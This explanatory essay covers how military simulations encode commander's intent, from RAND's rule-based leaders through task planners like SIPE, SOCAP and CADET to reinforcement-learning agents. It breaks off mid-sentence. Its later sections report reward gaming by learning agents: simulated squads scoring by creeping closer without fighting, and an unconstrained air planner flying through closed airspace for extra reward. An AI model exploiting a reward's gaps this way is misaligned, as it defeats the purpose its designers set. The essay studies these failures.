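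Political decisions depended on the leaders' temperament, which RAND did not claim to know, so it wrote several Soviet leaderships, or "Ivans", and several American ones, or "Sams". Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) describe the procedure in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*. Before writing the rules, the analyst limits the range of scenarios, writes a short prose portrait of the leadership, fills in a checklist of attributes, sketches decision trees, marks the likeliest escalations and sets down guiding principles. In one sample rule, an Ivan treats NATO mobilisation as strategic warning of a general conventional war in Europe, though another Ivan could interpret it differently.

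Their example, Ivan K, is somewhat aggressive, takes risks and has contempt for the United States. He believes that Soviet military doctrine is basically correct but does not always apply. He does not intend to start a war in Europe, but if he found himself in one he would try to keep it short, limited and decisive.

Kahan, Schwabe and Davis (1985), in *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents*, defined the attributes more exactly. For example, an agent whose "operational daring" is "doctrinaire" considers only standard plans, while a "daring" one will consider an unorthodox plan if the payoff is large enough. Most attributes also have a priority from 1 to 5, which settles conflicts between them. If two priorities differ by two or more, the higher one prevails. If they differ by one, the agent may depart from an attribute by one step on its scale. If they are equal and 3 or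 above, the attribute that favours inaction prevails.

Suppose a Sam is willing to strike first with nuclear weapons if he expects a nuclear attack, but also likes to consult his allies. Intelligence now predicts a Soviet strike, and his allies oppose striking first. If the nuclear attribute has the higher priority, this Sam will begin by considering a demonstrative nuclear strike. If consultation ranks higher, he will consider it only after other plans have failed.

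This arithmetic was a proposal for later programs. In 1986 Davis and colleagues were using the checklists only to help people write and discuss rules. More precision might not have made the models more accurate anyway. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed, middle-of-the-roadish" and unlike any Soviet leader the West would meet in a crisis, while others found it very realistic. Davis and colleagues took this as a reason to keep several models, since the subject had specialists with opinions but no real experts. The disagreement also shows a limit of readable rules, because reviewers could see exactly which beliefs were written into Ivan K but couldn't establish whether a Soviet leader would hold them.

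### Rules for companies, tanks and pilots

The RSAS had no commander as junior as the captain of Company A. Simulations of single units also use rules, often as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states, such as "advance", "fight" and "hold", with conditions for moving between them. ModSAF, the US Army simulation that preceded OneSAF, used these machines for its simulated units' tasks. State machines suit battle drills, which doctrine already describes as set responses to set events, but they become unwieldy as states are added, because each new state may need connections to many existing ones. Behaviour trees, used in video games such as *Halo 2*, reduce this problem by rechecking a ranked set of options, so that "take cover" can interrupt whatever the unit is doing.

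Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, is more flexible. Some of its rules propose actions, and others choose among them based on the agent's current goals. TacAir-Soar, a program built on it, flew simulated American aircraft in a large military exercise in 1997. A simulated pilot could break off a patrol to intercept an intruder and then resume the patrol, which requires some memory of what it was doing and why. But the goals and the rules connecting them still came from people who had interviewed pilots and studied their tactics.

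British analysts worked on the level in between, the commander of a formation. *Representing the C2 process in simulations* (2002) argues that a model of conflict must include command decisions if simulated forces are to behave realistically, and ranks representing them among the hardest problems in defence analysis. James Moffat, of Britain's defence research laboratory, developed command agents with a deliberate planner, which allocates forces across the whole operation, and a rapid planner, which handles local decisions. The rapid planner draws on research by Gary Klein, the psychologist who collected the intent statements. Klein found that experienced commanders under pressure seldom compare options, and instead recognise a familiar type of situation and do what usually works in it. Moffat's rapid planner similarly reduces the local battle to a few measures, such as the ratio of forces,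 and matches these to stored patterns, each linked to a course of action.

This resembles RAND's 1981 Red Agent but has a better psychological argument behind it. Klein's commanders also recognise which goals make sense in a situation, whereas if a pattern is built from force ratios, whoever attached the course of action to it has to supply the goal. Similarly, a state machine moves Company A from "advance" to "hold" when the company reaches the bridge, regardless of why the bridge matters.

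### What rules buy and what they cost

*Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes the RSAS rules as statements that people could read and a computer could execute. A general who disliked a decision could find the line that produced it and have it changed. A rerun with everything else held constant then showed the effect of the change.

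This let analysts vary strategy, which mattered because studies that hold it fixed can mislead. In one set of runs, Davis and Howe gave each side the equivalent of 18 divisions and changed only the defender's plan. A classic forward defence ended in sudden, catastrophic defeat. The defence held when the plan allowed selected retreats to better lines, or used intelligence to reinforce weak sectors early. The scenario was hypothetical, so the runs are weak evidence of how a real war would have gone, but they show that the choice of plan could decide the result in the model.

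Davis and Howe, who worked on the system, judge it highly successful, but they report that most users developed good baseline strategies and added little conditional logic. Some only used it to run old-fashioned scripts of orders faster. An organisation needed about two people for six months, mostly to gain experience with the system, before it could use more than its superficial features. The Pentagon's Joint Staff had a better experience. Howe, Shlapak and Jones report in *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies* that a combination of analytic war plans and the analysts' own plans proved flexible and robust, although the naval models were underdeveloped.

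Gaps in the rules are harder to fix with more staff time. A table covering every combination of only ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows, and a war involves far more than ten conditions. Davis accepted that the rule base would always have gaps and tried to make them visible. Decision tables helped analysts see which cases they had covered, and an agent warned its user when it had only the most general guidance for a situation. These warnings are an advantage over a program that presents every answer with equal confidence. But an agent can give one only if it can distinguish the situation from those its specific rules cover, and a person must still supply the missing decision.

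The rules were also limited to what the simulation measured. Davis and Howe concede that they had no way to represent a commander's "feel" for the battle. Davis and Williams (1982), in *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games*, had already raised a similar problem with leadership and morale, which they thought too important to ignore but for which no reliable data existed. Where a combat model had little credibility, they preferred to write the event into the script. An analyst could specify a surprise Soviet breakthrough, without explaining how it happened, and study whether NATO could contain it. This is reasonable for a study of containment, but it means the analyst decides the outcome of an event that a commander's skill might have prevented.

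### The bridge order as rules

Here is the bridge order as a small war plan in RAND's style, with invented package names and a single bound:

```
BOUND       the bridge cannot carry the brigade's vehicles

PHASE seize
  issue package ATTACK_BRIDGE
  sleep until bridge held, or 06:00, or bound broken
  if bridge held:   start PHASE hold
  if 06:00 passed:  notify battalion, recommend extension
  if bound broken:  notify battalion, no recommendation

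PHASE hold
  issue package DEFEND_BRIDGE
  sleep until brigade across, or bound broken
  if bound broken:  notify battalion, no recommendation
```

The purpose does not appear in these lines, but it shaped two of them. The author knew what the bridge was for, and so wrote the bound in terms of the brigade's vehicles and added a second phase that lasts until the brigade is across.

When the enemy destroys the bridge, the bound breaks as soon as a patrol or a drone could have reported the damage. Company A then notifies the battalion instead of marching to a pair of coordinates and declaring success, and the outcome depends on the battalion's reply.

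| Battalion's response | Result for Company A |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | Continues towards the ruins under the existing plan |
| Authorises a contingent action | Scouts the ford, if the plan has a package for that |
| Acts with its own forces | Continues as before while, say, the battalion's scouts look for a crossing |
| Changes the plan | Begins a ford-crossing plan from its present position |

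Company A reaches the ford only if somebody has already written a suitable package or plan. The author need not have known about this ford, because a general package that searches the terrain data for other crossings within 10 km would find it. An officer who knew river-crossing doctrine might well have put such a package in the library. Without it, the program cannot assemble one from the purpose, since that is the job of a task planner.

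In the second event, Company A takes the bridge at 05:00 and moves into the hold phase. This is an improvement on the order-language version, in which the company had no goal left. The company takes up positions around the bridge while the enemy force moves towards the crossing area. The bridge can still carry vehicles, so the bound stays intact and nobody notifies the battalion. The bound breaks only if the enemy gets close enough to wreck the bridge, and by then half the brigade may be on the far side.

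A second bound, "enemy within 2 km of the crossing site", would give earlier warning. The plan's author could have thought to add it after reading RAND's list of types, which includes signs of an enemy strategy that the plan does not cover. The list also includes unexpected success, so a third bound could trigger a report of the early capture and let the brigade cross sooner. Even with these bounds, Company A would stay at the bridge until the battalion replied, unless its plan already authorised it to send two platoons forward to block the enemy.

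## Breaking a commander's goal into tasks

A task planner assembles its own packages of orders, unlike a RAND war plan. It starts from a goal and uses stored rules, called methods, to break it into smaller tasks until a simulated unit can carry out each one. Researchers call this task decomposition, or hierarchical task network planning.

For the bridge order, a planner would work roughly like this:

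1. It takes the goal "the brigade holds the far bank" and finds the stored methods for reaching it. Suppose there are two, crossing by bridge and crossing by ford.
2. It tests each method's preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can use the method. Crossing by bridge requires an intact bridge, and there is one.
3. It replaces the goal with the method's subtasks.
4. It breaks down each subtask in the same way until only executable actions remain.
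5. It works out the effects of each action and updates a projected state of the world, so that it can test later preconditions against the situation expected at that point.
6. It assigns units and times, checking that no unit has to be in two places at once and that the attack can end by 06:00.

If a step fails, many planners go back and try another method. If everything succeeds, the result is a tree:

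```
GOAL  the brigade holds the far bank
|   method: cross by bridge         requires an intact bridge
|-- GOAL  Company A holds the bridge
|   |   method: ground attack       requires a company fit to attack
|   |-- ACTION  march to the bridge
|   |-- ACTION  attack the bridge
|-- ACTION  the brigade crosses     requires Company A to hold the bridge
|-- ACTION  the brigade occupies the far bank
```

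The actions a₁ to aₙ, read from top to bottom, are the plan. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, write pre(a) for an action's preconditions and γ(s, a) for the state that action a produces from state s. Starting from state s₀, the plan works if, for every i from 1 to n:

> sᵢ₋₁ satisfies pre(aᵢ)  and  sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

A simulator can execute this list of actions without the rest of the tree, but the tree records their purpose. A program can follow the branch upwards from "attack the bridge" to find that Company A needs the bridge so that the brigade can hold the far bank.

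### How SIPE stored a reason

David Wilkins, of the research institute SRI International, built a general-purpose planner called SIPE in the early 1980s. He then added ways to monitor and repair its plans, with a mobile robot as the motivating example. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes two kinds of link that record why a step is in the plan. One runs from each subtask to its parent, and the other runs from a condition to the later step that depends on it. For example, a link from Company A's hold on the bridge to the brigade's crossing would mean that the company had to keep the bridge until the brigade had crossed. If a condition is the goal of the whole plan, SIPE stores the word PURPOSE in place of the second link.

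SIPE also treats goals and tasks differently. It can use any method in its library to reach a goal, but it can carry out a task using only the methods that the author listed for that task. If a programmer enters the bridge order as the task "seize the bridge", SIPE can vary only how Company A does so, whereas entering it as the goal "the brigade holds the far bank" lets SIPE use any crossing method in its library.

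When something unexpected happens, a person or another program enters the new facts. SIPE adds a "Mother Nature" action with those effects, then checks the rest of the plan for six kinds of problem. These include an action whose main effect has been undone, a condition that a later step needs but that has lapsed, and a method whose precondition no longer holds. For many problems, SIPE first looks for a substitute object. In one of Wilkins's examples with toy blocks, the goal was to put any blue block on any red one. Another block landed on the red block that SIPE had chosen, so SIPE switched to a second red block and kept the rest of the plan. When no substitute exists, SIPE can turn the lapsed condition back into a goal, or delete everything below a failed method and plan again from the parent. It can also drop steps whose purpose the unexpected event has already achieved.

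Some later planners repair plans without the tree. Zaidins and colleagues compared three repair algorithms. One of them, REWRITE, keeps the list of actions but not the tree, and searches for a complete legal plan that begins with exactly the actions already executed. The other two, SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER, keep the tree and retry the task above the failure. In one test, a satellite's instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER calibrated it again, but REWRITE could not, because no legal plan contained two calibrations without an observation between them. REWRITE repaired 60% to 85% of the satellite problems, while the others repaired all of them. But in a factory domain, REWRITE solved every problem, partly because the researchers had added an action for resetting an order.

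Even with a tree, a repair can miss some of the conditions a plan depends on. IPYHOPPER checks only the preconditions of individual actions, whereas SHOPFIXER also checks those of the methods above them. If a crossing method required the site to be out of enemy artillery range, but no individual action did, IPYHOPPER could accept a plan to cross within range.

### SOCAP and the effect of deterrence

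SRI built the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning (SOCAP) around a later version of the planner, SIPE-2, and demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command in Florida and at the Pentagon in early 1992. The top goal in the demonstration was to protect a developing country's territory against its neighbours. According to Skidmore's *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, SOCAP broke this goal down by selecting a type of mission, such as a show of force, and creating a subgoal for each enemy threat in its database. For each threat it then chose an operation and a unit, and added a subgoal of getting the unit there in time. Finished plans contained 100 to 200 actions.

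SOCAP had 50 to 100 operators, SIPE-2's term for its planning rules. Desimone explains in *SOCAP* that several of them described different ways to deter an enemy army, navy or air force. Each had its own preconditions and resource needs, but all had the same effect of deterring an enemy force. Because the goal was separate from the method, the planner could look for another operation with the same effect if one became impossible. A fixed order to send a brigade to the border would not allow this.

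In SOCAP, an operation counted as deterring the enemy only because the operator's author had listed deterrence among its effects. Desimone wanted feedback from a combat simulator to guide the choice of operations, but SOCAP had none.

Its builders found that decomposition suited military planning because the levels of the tree roughly matched decisions made at successive headquarters. Time and resources were harder to handle. SIPE-2 could order actions but could not reason about how long they took, so it might leave operations dated day 24 and day 26 unordered. A division could take part in several operations at once only if someone had worked out in advance how to share it among them.

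SOCAP also assigned a friendly unit to every enemy threat. If three small enemy forces were close together, it planned three responses, whereas a staff officer might have sent one larger force. Bienkowski (1996) reports in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* that SRI later dealt with every problem on its list of early lessons except this one. Critics also argued that the planner's representation could not capture economy and unity of force, both long-standing principles of doctrine. Bienkowski replied that they were overlooking SOCAP's value for exploring alternatives and doing tedious, detailed planning, which may be true but doesn't answer the criticism.

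SOCAP's output did not include the reasons in its tree. SOCAP produced a dated list of major forces, a second program added supporting units, and a third, called DART, checked whether transport could deliver them on time. The resulting schedule listed units, means of transport and dates. Someone with only the schedule could delay a ship but could not tell whether a different brigade would deter the same enemy. At the demonstration, SRI's team showed that changing the high-level plan in SOCAP could fix a transport problem.

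In 1994 and 1995 SRI also connected SOCAP to a tool for planning air campaigns. In the test scenario, allied forces wanted to respond to a troop build-up without provoking a wider war. SOCAP was given this goal as rules of engagement, including a ban on strikes within 5 km of civilian population centres or more than 200 km from the demilitarised zone, but a target could satisfy every rule and still be provocative. Colonel Bob Plebanek, one of the officers who used the air planning tool, found SOCAP's actions hard to track. He wanted to see the criteria and trade-offs behind its choices, and thought the commander's style should be able to influence the plan.

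### Planning a battle with CADET

SOCAP planned for a whole theatre, and its combat operations had little detail. The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) planned battles for brigades and divisions. The Carnegie Group began developing it in 1996 with US Army funding. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET expanded a commander's sketch and statement, typically 2 to 20 high-level tasks, into as many as 500 detailed actions. This took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

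CADET had to plan and schedule together because each decision affected the others. A unit that arrives minutes after the enemy may have to do something different from one that arrives minutes before. A detour to avoid the enemy changes the arrival time and the fuel needed, and losses determine what the unit can do next. CADET therefore expanded 10 to 20 activities at a time, starting with the most constrained and most important. It worked out their timing, routes, units, losses and supplies before expanding more. Its developers found that much larger or smaller batches gave worse plans.

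Each timing decision narrowed the options for later ones. Suppose a seizing task must start between 30 minutes and 2 hours before a securing task. If the seizing task can start between 04:00 and 05:00, the securing task can start between 04:30 and 07:00.

For losses, CADET used a modified version of a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy:

> attacker's losses = K × pₐ × (D × t × p_d / A)^0.41
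> defender's losses = K × p_d × (D × t × p_d / A)^−0.41

A and D are the strengths of the attacker and defender, pₐ and p_d are factors for their postures, t is a terrain factor and K is a constant. Tripling the attacker's strength cuts its losses by about 36% and raises the defender's by about 57%. The developers adjusted the formula until its results matched experienced officers' judgement, which made the estimates credible to users but did not show that they were accurate.

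CADET rarely went back to try another option. If a plan missed a deadline or ran short of supplies, CADET finished it anyway and highlighted the fault. Officers often knew a workaround that the program's rules did not include, or were willing to accept the risk to achieve the objective.

CADET used rules for action, reaction and counteraction to generate the enemy's behaviour. For example, when one unit passes through another's lines to attack, both are exposed to artillery. Under one rule, CADET therefore checked for enemy guns within range and added their fire to the plan as a reaction. Under a second rule, it added a friendly counteraction, in which the guns were located and fired on. CADET stopped at the counteraction because its developers found that further steps added detail without making the plan more useful. It did not search for the enemy's best move, so it might plan for a reaction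 that a competent enemy would avoid.

### Anchor points and intent tags

Officers leave much unsaid even in a short order. A commander who wants two attacks to start together could mean that both units should set off, enter their objectives or open fire at the same time. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, explain that CADET stored an "anchor point" for each type of activity to define when it starts. A seizure starts with the first movement inside the area to be seized, and a task called "close with and engage" starts with the first attack on a target. In the formal bridge order, "start at 04:00" would then mean that Company A enters the crossing site at 04:00, so it must set off earlier. Officers from another army might choose a different anchor, and Ground and colleagues wanted users to be able to change such definitions in the field.

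The developers also found that a task's name did not determine when the task had succeeded. A supporting attack usually cannot defeat the enemy in front of it, but it can still succeed by helping the main attack. A simulation that treats every attack as an attempt to remove the enemy will make the supporting unit fight too long and take too many losses. CADET already had a rule for breaking off once the enemy had been reduced to a certain level, but this did not cover the general case. Artillery raised the same problem because it may fire to suppress the enemy, mask a movement, defeat a unit or destroy it.

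CADET's developers therefore added intent to the tasks. In a sample input, a Blue attack on a Red company has the tag "intent = attrit", which means wearing the enemy down without trying to eliminate it. The tag changes how long the attack lasts, and so the losses on both sides. A minefield's intent determines how densely to lay the mines, and so how many rounds the guns must fire. A unit that meets the enemy while advancing to seize an objective also reacts differently from one making a feint.

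These tags affected the simulated battle, unlike the Why in the Dutch experiment with BML, but they are narrower than commander's intent. "Attrit" gives the program a level of damage to aim for but doesn't link the attack to the main effort. If the main attack succeeded early, the tag alone would give the program no basis for stopping the supporting attack.

### Nine officers grade the plans

CADET's developers compared it with human staffs on five brigade-sized offensive scenarios from past US exercises. Each staff had produced a synchronization matrix, a table with times across the top and functions such as manoeuvre and logistics down the side. The developers ran CADET on the same commanders' concepts, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2% to 3% of its entries. They then prepared each plan in two styles, tidying copies of the staffs' matrices to look computer-made and adding spelling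 mistakes to copies of CADET's. Nine officers, mostly on active duty, graded four packages each without knowing whether CADET or a staff had produced them.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.0, on a ten-point scale where 5 stood for typical current practice. Ground and colleagues report that CADET did better in two scenarios, did worse in two, and tied in one. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with about 16 for a staff plan.

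The evidence for the time saving is stronger than the evidence on quality. The 16 hours are an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises, and the 0.4 hours exclude entering the commander's concept, but these details can't account for such a large difference. On quality, with only 36 reviews (nine judges with four packages each) and such scattered grades, the test could have missed a real difference of a full point.

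The grades are also weak evidence of how well CADET handled intent. The judges assessed whether a plan was correct, feasible and complete, and how it compared with the usual standard. CADET and the staffs started from the same concept, in which a human commander had already chosen the objectives, and no judge saw a plan disrupted. A planner that deleted every link between its tasks and their purposes could have printed the same matrix and earned the same grade. CADET's users struggled to understand its matrices even though the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix may work as shorthand for a planner's own reasoning but not as an explanation of someone else's.

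### The bridge order after each event

Suppose a planner with SIPE's repair rules has produced the tree for the bridge order. Before Company A sets off, someone enters that the enemy has destroyed the bridge. The "cross by bridge" method requires an intact bridge, so the planner looks for another one. If there is none, it deletes everything below that method, returns to the goal of holding the far bank, and tries the ford method. If the terrain data include the ford 5 km to the north and show that it is shallow enough, the new plan sends Company A there, without anyone having had to link this ford to this order in advance.

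The result depends on where the author put the requirement for an intact bridge. If it belonged to the attack method, one level down, SIPE would return only to the goal "Company A holds the bridge", which no other method could achieve. Wilkins suggested that SIPE could look further up the tree when repairs kept failing, but he had not implemented this. IPYHOPPER does move up the tree when every option below has failed, so it could switch to the ford even if Company A was already on the march. REWRITE could not switch in that case, because it would need a legal plan that began with a march to the bridge and then crossed at the ford.

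The terrain data might show the ford but not its depth. SIPE lets an author specify that a method applies only when a certain fact is unknown, so one method could send a patrol to measure the ford and then branch on the depth, as a sensible company commander would. The deadline could still rule out the ford, since the walk takes more than an hour and SIPE-2 could not relax a constraint. CADET would instead present the late plan with the missed deadline highlighted, and an officer could decide whether a late crossing was better than none.

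In the second event, Company A captures the bridge early and without a fight. SIPE would detect that the attack's main effect was already true and remove the attack from the plan. It would respond to the approaching enemy only if some condition in the plan ruled out an enemy near the crossing. If the author had required the area to be clear of enemies before the brigade crossed, and this was true when SIPE made the plan, SIPE would have stored it as a condition to monitor until the crossing. Once the enemy came too close, SIPE would turn the condition into a goal and search for a way to achieve it, such as blocking the enemy's approach, whereas RAND's bound could only trigger a report.

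The planner must then find a unit to block while Company A holds the bridge. If the model treats Company A as a single resource, the company cannot do both, the same problem SOCAP had with divisions. If the model represents its three platoons separately, the planner can send two forward and keep one at the bridge.

Before the operation, CADET could have used a rule for river crossings to add an enemy attack on the crossing site as the reaction and a blocking force as the counteraction. But if the enemy came from a direction the rule did not cover, an officer would have to revise the plan, because CADET could not yet replan continuously during an operation.

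## Objectives as reward functions and constraints

People write the methods a task planner uses, such as crossing by ford, but a learning agent works out its own by trial and error. It tries to raise a score, which people define with a formula called the reward function. The agent can learn about the purpose of an operation only from this score or from limits on what it may do.

Most learning agents in combat simulations use reinforcement learning, which repeats one cycle thousands or millions of times:

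1. The simulation gives the agent the current state, such as the positions and strengths of the units.
2. The agent chooses an action using its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state.
3. The simulation carries out the action and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

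An action can also affect rewards that arrive much later. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army prototype that generates plans for small units, and gives the standard formula. The agent should maximise the expected value (the average over many runs) of

> Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, as in Corbett's prototype, a reward 100 decisions away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 decisions away keeps less than 1%. This matters for commander's intent because purposes tend to be achieved late. For example, Company A fights for the bridge first, and the brigade crosses afterwards.

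### Rewards, constraints and permitted actions

A designer can express an objective in four ways, which affect training differently.

| Device | Effect on the agent | Example for the bridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | Adds points once, at the end of a run | 100 points if the brigade holds the far bank |
| Intermediate reward | Adds or subtracts points during the run | 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed |
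| Hard constraint | Rules out behaviour that breaks a limit too often, whatever it scores | The enemy retakes the bridge in at most 5% of runs |
| Limit on permitted actions | Removes choices before the agent can make them | No platoon leaves the bridge until the brigade is across |

A terminal reward comes closest to an end state, but it gives the agent little to learn from. An agent that begins by moving at random may never get a brigade across a river, and then every run scores zero. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for events they expect to lead to success. With enough computing power, these additional rewards may be unnecessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded only for the final win or loss reached superhuman play in an online strategy game. In a smaller test, intermediate rewards gave a lead of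 150 rating points after 24 hours of training, but only 90 after 48. However, the game's rules define exactly what counts as a win, and an order to "hold the far bank" does not.

Corbett's prototype shows how intermediate rewards can go wrong. A simulated squad had to destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers in a mock village at the National Training Center. The simulated squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. Of the five variants Corbett trained, the three with the highest average rewards, between 7.75 and 8.66, had no kills or losses. The only variant that killed any enemies averaged 2.04.

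Corbett attributes this to the agents settling too early on a mediocre solution. The point values may have made that solution attractive, since destroying all ten soldiers earns 9.5 points, while a squad that edges closer for all 5,000 decisions in a run can earn 10 without firing a shot. Corbett calls "attack to destroy" a task and purpose, but these points reward only the task, which the agents did not learn.

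Doctrine is easiest to encode as limits on permitted actions. Programmers call such a limit a mask because it gives a forbidden action a probability of zero. A mask works from the first day of training and needs no points. Unlike doctrine, it allows no exceptions. The mask in the table would stop Company A from abandoning the bridge, but also from sending two platoons forward to block the approaching enemy.

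### Black's commanders, managers and operators

In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Scotty Black (2024), a US Marine officer, tried to train a whole chain of command in Atlatl, a simple simulation in which units move and fight on a board of hexagons. Blue gains a point for each point of damage it does to Red and loses one for each point it takes. A side also earns 24 points per phase for controlling a city, or 12 for each of two cities, and a full turn has two phases, one for each side's moves. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) explains that the cities stand in for all operations to seize and hold something. But a side keeps control of a city after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters. If the bridge were scored as a city, Company A could drive over it, carry on and still collect points for holding it.

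Black's agents worked at three levels. A commander chose a large square of the board for its managers, each manager chose a smaller square inside it for its units, and an operator moved or fired a single unit. Black wrote several reward functions for each level. Some managers learned from rewards for occupying cities, others from rewards for preserving their own strength, and a "kamikaze" manager from rewards for destroying the enemy at any cost. The general-purpose manager's reward was:

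> reward = max(R − P, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + B

R is the score that the manager's units have accumulated, P is a 25-point penalty for choosing the same square as another manager, and B is a 25-point bonus at the end of the game. The bonus discouraged units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn. Because the first part could not fall below zero, a manager whose units lost narrowly got the same reward as one whose units were wiped out.

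Before combining the levels, Black tested each behaviour against a scripted opponent, using a larger board for each higher level. The scores can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Level | Best learned behaviour | Learned with a reward for kills | Best scripted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 144 | −233 | 124 |
| Manager | 53 | −86 | 195 |
| Commander | −391 | −444 | −784 |

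Rewarding kills did worse than the best alternative at every level. This is partly because the game gives so many points for cities, but it also shows that rewarding an activity that is only part of the objective can lower overall performance.

Each level of the full hierarchy predicted the final score of each available behaviour and chose the best. Over 10,000 games, the hierarchy averaged −949. The opponent's own script, playing Blue without any hierarchy, averaged 94. The best three-level combination, made up entirely of scripts that headed for cities, averaged −9. Black suggests that the full hierarchy may have done poorly because the training scenarios differed too much from the test, because decisions at different levels conflicted, or because nobody retuned the parts after joining them. The managers and commanders had also trained with scripted subordinates, which behaved differently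 from the ones they later commanded.

A commander in this hierarchy gave its managers only a square on the board, with no reason for the order, and operators received no information from outside their own square. An operator at the bridge could not detect an enemy force approaching from beyond it, and had been given no purpose by which to judge whether that force mattered.

Black and Darken (2025) got better results with a simpler division of labour in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, in which a learned manager decided where to send groups of three units and scripts handled the fighting. This combination averaged 490, compared with −1 for scripts alone and −603 for agents that had learned to control individual units. However, each manager was trained and tested on the same ten starting positions. In the dissertation that includes this experiment, Black reports that a manager given new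 positions every time did not beat the script.

Researchers have also built hierarchies for air combat. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the commander's reward consists only of points for kills and a penalty for certain events. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds points for exploiting favourable situations and subtracts points for lost aircraft. Neither reward includes a term for completing a mission. A commander that had to protect a transport plane would need one, because otherwise it could score well by leaving the transport to chase fighters.

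### Air strikes in Command: Modern Operations

A study from November 2026 separates the mission's score from limits that no score can buy off. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained agents to plan air strikes in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed wargame simulator. The agent makes one decision per mission, so there is no discounting. It chooses a course of action with six factors:

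- whether a separate flight attacks the air defences before the strike aircraft set out, at the same time or not at all
- the strike aircraft's route
- the route of the flight that attacks the air defences
- close-in or long-range weapons
- whether decoys fly ahead
- the share of air-defence sites that may survive before the strike aircraft turn back

With 12 routes there are 8,640 combinations. A script flies the chosen plan, and the reward is

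> R = 0.40S + 0.35V − 0.10E − 0.08 min(U/u\*, 1) − 0.05F + 0.02T

S is the share of target value destroyed, weighted by priority, and V is the share of crewed aircraft that survive. E is the share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working defences. U is the number of expendable aircraft lost, and u\* is the number allowed. F is the share of fuel used, and T is 1 if the weapons are released on time.

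Losing one of six crewed aircraft affects this score as much as leaving about 15% of the target value intact. A commander might not accept that exchange, so Bagci and colleagues added three limits. At least 90% of the crewed aircraft must survive, which with four or six aircraft means all of them. Every survivor must return with at least 15% of its fuel, and no crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace. A plan may break these limits in at most 5% of missions.

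Each agent trained on 8,000 simulated missions in five scenarios. Bagci and colleagues repeated the training three times and tested the trained agents on new layouts.

| Planner | Mean reward | Missions that broke a limit | Missions not pressed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without limits | 0.686 | 44% | 0% |
| Learner with a penalty for the average rate of violations | 0.581 | 0.4% | 27% |
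| Learner restricted to plans it predicts to be safe | 0.574 | 0.5% | 26% |
| Fixed rule labelled "Doctrinal" | 0.488 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0% | 100% |

The learner without limits committed 1,325 violations in 3,000 missions, 1,000 of them flights through closed airspace. The reward had no term for closed airspace, which a human planner would have known to avoid without being told. Routes through it earned slightly more than the open routes the learners had found.

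HardNet-PPO, the method in the third row, uses the missions flown so far to estimate each plan's chance of breaking a limit. It allows a plan only if the highest of five estimates is 5% or less. It also rules out strike routes that cross closed airspace. The penalty method did as well for the single plan each learner recommended. But when the researchers sampled other plans from the learned policies, as a tool would to offer a staff alternatives, the penalty method's plans broke limits in 174 of 3,000 missions and HardNet-PPO's in 19. A learner with a low average can also be dangerous in a particular scenario. One that used another method broke limits in 3.4% of its missions overall but in 17% of those in one scenario.

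Cancelling a mission earns a reward of 0.34, about half that of a successful strike, because every aircraft survives. In the two hardest scenarios, the constrained learners usually cancelled, even though safe and effective plans existed. One HardNet-PPO policy attacked in all 200 test missions of one scenario and broke no limits, but it destroyed no targets. It would have looked excellent if judged only by its counts of violations and cancelled missions.

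The "Doctrinal" rule is to attack the air defences first, use long-range weapons and never turn back. Following it broke no limits in one scenario but lost crewed aircraft in 194 of 200 missions in another. Bagci and colleagues warn that the rule, despite its name, does not represent any force's doctrine, so the result is evidence against applying one procedure everywhere, not against doctrine in general.

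In this study, only the list of targets and their priorities reflects the purpose of the strike. If the strike was meant to blind the enemy's radar before a later attack, destroying a second radar that appeared nearby would add nothing to S.

### The bridge order as a score

Suppose Company A has taken the bridge early and the enemy is approaching. A learning agent is choosing between two plans, with invented results:

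| Plan | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Own vehicles lost | Chance that the brigade crosses | Score without the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the enemy | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Hold the bridge | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 15 |

The score gives 10 points for each vehicle destroyed and subtracts 5 for each one lost, so pursuing earns 8 × 10 − 2 × 5 = 70 and holding earns 2 × 10 − 1 × 5 = 15. The agent leaves the bridge, and the brigade probably fails to cross. The designer can add C points for a successful crossing. Holding then has the higher expected score if

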